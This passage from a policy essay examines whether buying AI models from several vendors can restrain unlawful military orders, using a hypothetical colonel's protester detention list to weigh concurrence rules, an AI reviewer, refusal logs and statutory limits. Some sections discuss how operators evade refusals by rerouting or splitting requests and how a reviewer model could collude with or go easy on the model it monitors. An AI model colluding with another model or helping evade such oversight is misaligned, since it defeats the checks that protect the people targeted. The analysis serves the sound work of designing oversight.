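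The contract papers provide a little more evidence. OpenAI's February amendment has a section on system oversight, and The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, and those agreements may have one.

Google's weaker terms fit the bidding-down argument, but they come from a single agreement. The Pentagon also threatened Anthropic with far more than the loss of a sale, so Anthropic's rivals may have conceded partly out of fear of punishment. Competition made the threat more credible, because the Pentagon could punish one vendor and still buy from others.

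### How separate are the vendors?

The vendors that might take a common position also depend on one another. Several of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements have close business ties to each other or to Anthropic. Nvidia backs Reflection, and its chips helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and had approval to provide OpenAI's models through its cloud at the highest classification level before OpenAI won its own award in June 2025. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, although both signed agreements with the Pentagon after it excluded Anthropic.

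Two companies can train very different models on the same Nvidia chips and the same cloud, and one model may refuse an order that the other accepts. Shared infrastructure is more of a problem for supply, since an outage at one cloud company could stop several vendors' models at once. GAO raised a similar concern about fighter engines. The main F-35 engine is derived from the F-22's, so one flaw could have affected most of the fighter fleet if the Pentagon bought no alternative.

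Shared infrastructure also gives a government another way to put pressure on a vendor. When Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, the order could have applied to the cloud companies that Anthropic needs to run Claude. If they had complied, Anthropic might have lost computing power as well as customers. An investor or cloud partner with its own Pentagon contracts also has reason to want a quick settlement. No public evidence shows that such a company has pressed a vendor to drop a safeguard, but a vendor that depends on the Pentagon's other suppliers is less free to refuse government demands than the number of separate companies suggests.

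### Dependence that outlasts any one vendor

Toh and Mullins argue that the deeper problem is the military's dependence on large technology companies, which changing vendors doesn't solve. They trace this dependence to a long change in policy. In the Second World War, government planners set prices and decided who got scarce materials. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left development to private industry and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. Officials expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but after the Cold War the defence industry merged into a few dominant companies, and costs didn't fall.

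The engine competition shows that rivalry can work, but the Air Force maintained it by splitting its orders after each competition when it could have given them all to one company. The Pentagon didn't say in its announcements of the AI agreements how it will divide work among the vendors, and some of them could merge or drop out, as earlier defence suppliers did.

Even if the vendors remain, competition among models may leave one company in control of the system around them. Palantir owns the Maven platform, which it developed with public money and licenses to the military. Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, so the Pentagon can replace Claude with ChatGPT and still depend on Palantir. Toh and Mullins think this control matters most for data, because whoever controls the data shapes the information every model receives. If important facts are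 missing from the platform, several vendors' models may all approve the same bad target.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, shares some of this concern. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it can't replicate and "cannot easily walk away from".

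Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key parts of military AI, starting with its data systems, while buying commercial products where they make sense. Government experts who understood the models could test vendors' claims and notice when a system was unsafe. But the plan would not restrain an official who gives an improper order unless some of those experts were independent of him. If the Pentagon also built and ran its own models, it would depend less on technology companies, but no outside vendor could then refuse such an order.

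## What rules would turn several vendors into a check?

Having several vendors does little to restrain an operator who can take a refused task to another model. A rule could change that by barring the operator from rerouting the task, or by ensuring that someone who can object learns of the refusal.

A hypothetical case helps to compare the possible rules. Protests are spreading in an American city, and the organisers have called a march for Saturday. On Wednesday, a colonel asks an AI model to use social media posts, purchased phone-location records and government files to list 400 leading protesters and their home addresses. He wants troops to detain them on Friday night. He says the purpose is "force protection", the military's term for guarding its own people and bases, and attaches a government lawyer's opinion that the plan is lawful.

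The plan is almost certainly unlawful. The First Amendment protects peaceful protest, and a federal statute bars the government from detaining citizens without authority from Congress. But a request that mentioned only a threat to a base and asked for names and addresses would look much like ordinary intelligence work. If one model refuses and nothing stops him, the colonel can send the request to the next model on his network, and perhaps nobody outside his office will know.

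### Requiring two vendors' models to agree

The US military already requires agreement for its most serious work. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

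A concurrence rule for AI would work similarly. Congress would list a few grave actions, such as choosing people inside the United States for detention. For those actions, a platform such as Maven would release a result only if models from two vendors had accepted the request. The law would also have to specify which two vendors, so that the operator couldn't choose the most lenient. Congress could withhold money from any platform without this control, and the Pentagon's testing office could inspect the control.

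The nuclear two-person rule is a limited precedent for an AI concurrence rule because it guards against people who act without authority, whereas the colonel has authority to give the order. Missile crews check whether a launch order is genuine, not whether it is wise, and the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The two-person rule does show that the military will accept extra staff and slower work when a mistake would be terrible, but an AI concurrence rule would also require a judgment on whether the order is lawful.

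Either model can stop the colonel's request if it is labelled as a detention list, so he would call it something else. To catch the relabelled request, the rule would have to depend on what the model produces, whatever the stated purpose. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, contains a suitable definition, which covers any "dossier, watchlist, score, profile, targeting package" or other record organised mainly around an identifiable person. The colonel could still ask for the names in one request and the addresses in another, then have a clerk merge them in a spreadsheet, so the rule would also have to cover each part.

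The rule could also fail if officials chose the second model badly. An open-weight model retrained to refuse nothing would satisfy a two-vendor requirement but add no protection. The lock would have to accept only tested versions, and somebody outside the command would have to control the list.

Delay in combat is a serious objection to a concurrence rule only if the rule is broad. A ship under missile attack can't wait for two models to check whether firing is lawful, but compiling a list of protesters is not that urgent. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, also before the Senate, already makes an exception for such emergencies. It exempts systems used only against incoming munitions when there is no time for a person to authorise each shot, provided that deaths or serious injuries are not foreseeable.

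Mistaken refusals would be a more frequent problem, since either model could block a proper request. A duty lawyer from outside the command could overrule such refusals within minutes and record the reason. That would help correct mistakes, but it would also give the colonel someone to persuade, and he already has one lawyer's opinion.

### A reviewer outside the chain of command

One vendor's model could do the task while another's reads the requests and results and reports suspicious ones to the Pentagon's inspector general. The second model would not have to approve requests in advance, so a mistaken report would take up some of an investigator's time but would not halt an operation. The reviewer could also read a week of requests together, so it would be more likely than a model approving requests one at a time to notice that separate requests for names, movements and addresses concern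 the same 400 people.

False alarms would still take up investigators' time. If a command made 10,000 requests a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 2% of them, investigators would receive 200 false reports daily. Even if the reviewer caught every improper order, those reports would be hard to find among the false ones. Limiting the review to requests about people in the United States would greatly reduce the number of false reports, but it would miss abuses abroad.

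For the invented order, timing matters most. Suppose the reviewer flags it on Wednesday evening. The inspector general can investigate and report but can't command troops, so the detentions go ahead on Friday unless he reaches someone who has that power and will use it. Congress could require the platform to hold flagged results until an investigator releases them. This would stop the colonel for a while, but it would also bring back the delays a reviewer is meant to avoid.

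The government also has considerable power over this overseer. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The law also lets the defence secretary stop an inspector general's investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, which in this case would be weeks after the march.

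Sending each report to Congress at the same time would make it harder to bury. Congress is only sometimes independent of the president. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has said oversight of the department will be his party's top priority there and that he wants to bring back an investigations subcommittee. Sending the reports to senior members of both parties would make this check depend less on who won the last election.

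One model may also go easy on another. As in Kim and colleagues' marking test, a reviewer that shares the working model's blind spot could unintentionally favour it by approving the colonel's list. Buying from a second vendor reduces this risk only as far as the two models differ. It would be worse if the working model hid something and the reviewer deliberately helped, but shared mistakes on test questions are not evidence of such cooperation.

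Some precautions work against both. The reviewer should read the colonel's own words and the data he asked for, because the working model's summary might leave out what makes the request suspicious. The platform should hide which vendor's model did the work and prevent the two models from exchanging messages. The inspector general could also plant fake improper orders without warning and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer reported most of the fake orders handled by one vendor's model but few of those handled by another's, the inspector general would have found a bias, whatever its cause.

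### Logging refusals and justifying rerouting

The platform would log every refusal, so an operator could still reroute a task but not secretly. If someone sent nearly the same request to another model, or reworded it for the same one, a named person would have to give a reason, and the record would go to the inspector general or to Congress. An officer whose medical question triggered a badly made filter could explain that in a sentence.

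This arrangement benefits more from variety than the others do, because one strict model is enough to create a record. It also has a close legal precedent, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, a yearly law that sets Pentagon policy, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving its own directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, how long it should last and which system it covers.

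A notice of rerouting could follow the same form with a much shorter deadline. Under a 24-hour rule, if one model refuses the colonel's request on Wednesday and he sends it to a more compliant one, by Thursday the committees have his name, the request and his reason, which might be "force protection, counsel approved". The second model still makes the list, so the log alone doesn't stop the order. It does give other people a day to stop it, and the colonel knows he may have to defend himself under oath. An officer who expects a presidential pardon has less to fear from that.

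Pending bills contain pieces of such a system. Gillibrand's would require high-risk military uses of AI, including analysis of people inside the country, to have logs good enough for investigations and a named decision-maker with the practical ability to halt the system. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would create a central repository of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's near-miss reporting, and require a classified briefing for Congress at least twice a year. Its list of incidents includes malfunctions and targets chosen against a commander's intent but doesn't mention refusals, although the defence secretary could add them as "other safety-related events". Congress could add both refusals and rerouting to the list with one sentence.

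The burden of giving written reasons depends on how often models refuse. At the rates Li and colleagues found for the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models in combat scenarios, a staff making 1,000 such requests would face roughly 80 to 180 refusals. People who have to justify themselves that often soon paste in a stock phrase. A workable rule would require automatic logging of everything and a written reason only in grave cases.

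The log records nothing if the colonel goes straight to a model he knows will accept, which is a major weakness. Sending each serious request to a randomly chosen model first would help, and investigators could also read a sample of accepted requests. The law would have to define what counts as a refusal and forbid platforms from automatically sending a refused task to another model.

Much of the log would rightly be classified, because a record of refused requests would also reveal military plans. The Pentagon could still publish quarterly counts of refused and rerouted requests by subject. If the number of rerouted requests about people in the United States rose from 3 to 300, journalists and voters would know what to ask about. Operators should not have access to the detailed log, because they could use it to find the most lenient model.

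Vendors also need some protection from the refusal log. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's refusals when it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, so a government could use the log to find the strictest vendor and exclude it. A vendor that foresaw this would train its model to refuse less. Congress could bar officials from treating a logged refusal as proof of a supply chain risk unless an independent review had found that the request was lawful and the refusal harmful.

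The people who see the log may matter as much as its official recipients. Schiff's bill would have the Pentagon update its whistleblower protections so that anyone who develops, operates or uses military AI could report concerns about civil liberties, anonymously where appropriate. Kelly's version protects operators who report unreliable systems or poor interfaces. It would not clearly cover an analyst who thinks the system works perfectly but the order is wrong.

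### One legal minimum for every vendor

Congress could set a common minimum instead of relying on differences between vendors. It would list things that no model sold to the military may help with, and require every vendor to train its model to refuse them. If the training worked, a colonel who asked every model on the network for help with something on the list would be refused each time.

Having elected legislators write the list of limits best answers those who object to companies limiting the armed forces. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, has complained that the military's rules can't be left "in the hands of one private company". Castro (2026) also argues in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leave them to private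 contracts or pressure from the executive.

A minimum set of refusals required by statute need not conflict with the government's demand for fewer refusals. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a draft clause for civilian agencies that would forbid an AI system to refuse work because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". A refusal that a statute requires is not discretionary. The instruction in Pete Hegseth's January memorandum to use models without policy constraints likewise applies only to constraints on lawful uses. But unless Congress writes the minimum, clauses like these push every vendor towards fewer refusals, with no limit on how few.

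Officials could enforce the minimum by testing models before they buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness and human oversight before officials award any contract. It also proposes a standard document listing each system's tests, training data and known failures. The tests could include how a model responds to unlawful orders. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues more broadly that buying rules can shape how developers design a system, while a legal review often covers only whether the military may use the finished product.

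The Pentagon already has to do part of this. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028. But vendors release new frontier models many times a year, so a model could be released and replaced before anyone assessed it. The definition of a major system also leaves out any with fewer than 500 users a year, which could exclude a special model that a small headquarters uses to track protesters.

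A single official test creates its own risk, because vendors that train their models for it will share its gaps. Every vendor's model might accept the colonel's request because it uses the words "force protection," which never appeared in the test. Secret test questions, written by several independent groups and changed often, would reduce this risk. So would leaving vendors free to refuse more than the minimum, though the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy favors giving them less freedom to refuse.

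Congress might base the wording of a minimum on the Gillibrand and Schiff bills, although their prohibitions cover how the Pentagon uses AI, not how vendors train it. Gillibrand's would bar the Pentagon from using AI to build a watchlist or dossier on a US citizen or permanent resident in the country, except for force protection against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The colonel would claim that exception, but a list of 400 people chosen for leading protests doesn't describe a specific threat, and the bill separately forbids using AI against people solely for activity that the First Amendment protects. A model trained on this text would have good grounds to refuse if it knew how the colonel chose the names.

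Schiff's bill would bar profiling people solely for exercising their rights. It would also bar tracking anyone's location in the United States without a warrant or other legal authority. The same limits would apply to any agency that received the results, so the army could not simply pass a list of people to federal police. But a later section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the prohibitions. The bill does not define such systems, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption covers an AI agent that compiles lists of people.

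### Why the rules would have to be law

Vendors could ask for any of these arrangements in their contracts, but contracts would be a weak basis for the check. Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, points out that contracts bind only those who sign them, and that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" of what counts as lawful. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI vendors may lack even that default procedure, since the parties have to negotiate their own. If the colonel broke OpenAI's terms on Friday, it might take a year or two for a dispute to establish that he had.

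OpenAI claims that its contract preserves today's law, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it probably doesn't. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's technical safeguards or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful request. A military user might not need an answer, because another company might accept the request. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

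A statute would apply whichever vendor the colonel chose, but Congress has not passed one on these points. Congress's main chance in 2026 was the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate committee's version would require AI-enabled weapons to record how they select targets, set up an incident store like Kelly's, and forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch. It is less specific than the separate Democratic bills about domestic surveillance, the issue that would matter most to the protesters. It also gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

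Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced her own limits in March, which her office said would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). She later told NOTUS that inclusion in the committee's starting text was a sign of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Gillibrand's stricter bill had no other supporters when she announced it, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments.

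The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its version, and Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Both versions also promote competition in AI buying, as Basumallik and colleagues note. That could bring in more vendors, but if one vendor refused a request, the provisions described here would still let an operator take it to another.

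President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to an Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms cover how companies police themselves. They don't limit what the government may ask a model to do or specify what should happen after a model refuses. An auditor might find that a vendor had weakened its safeguards, but the colonel could still get his list by Friday without breaking any of the reported terms.
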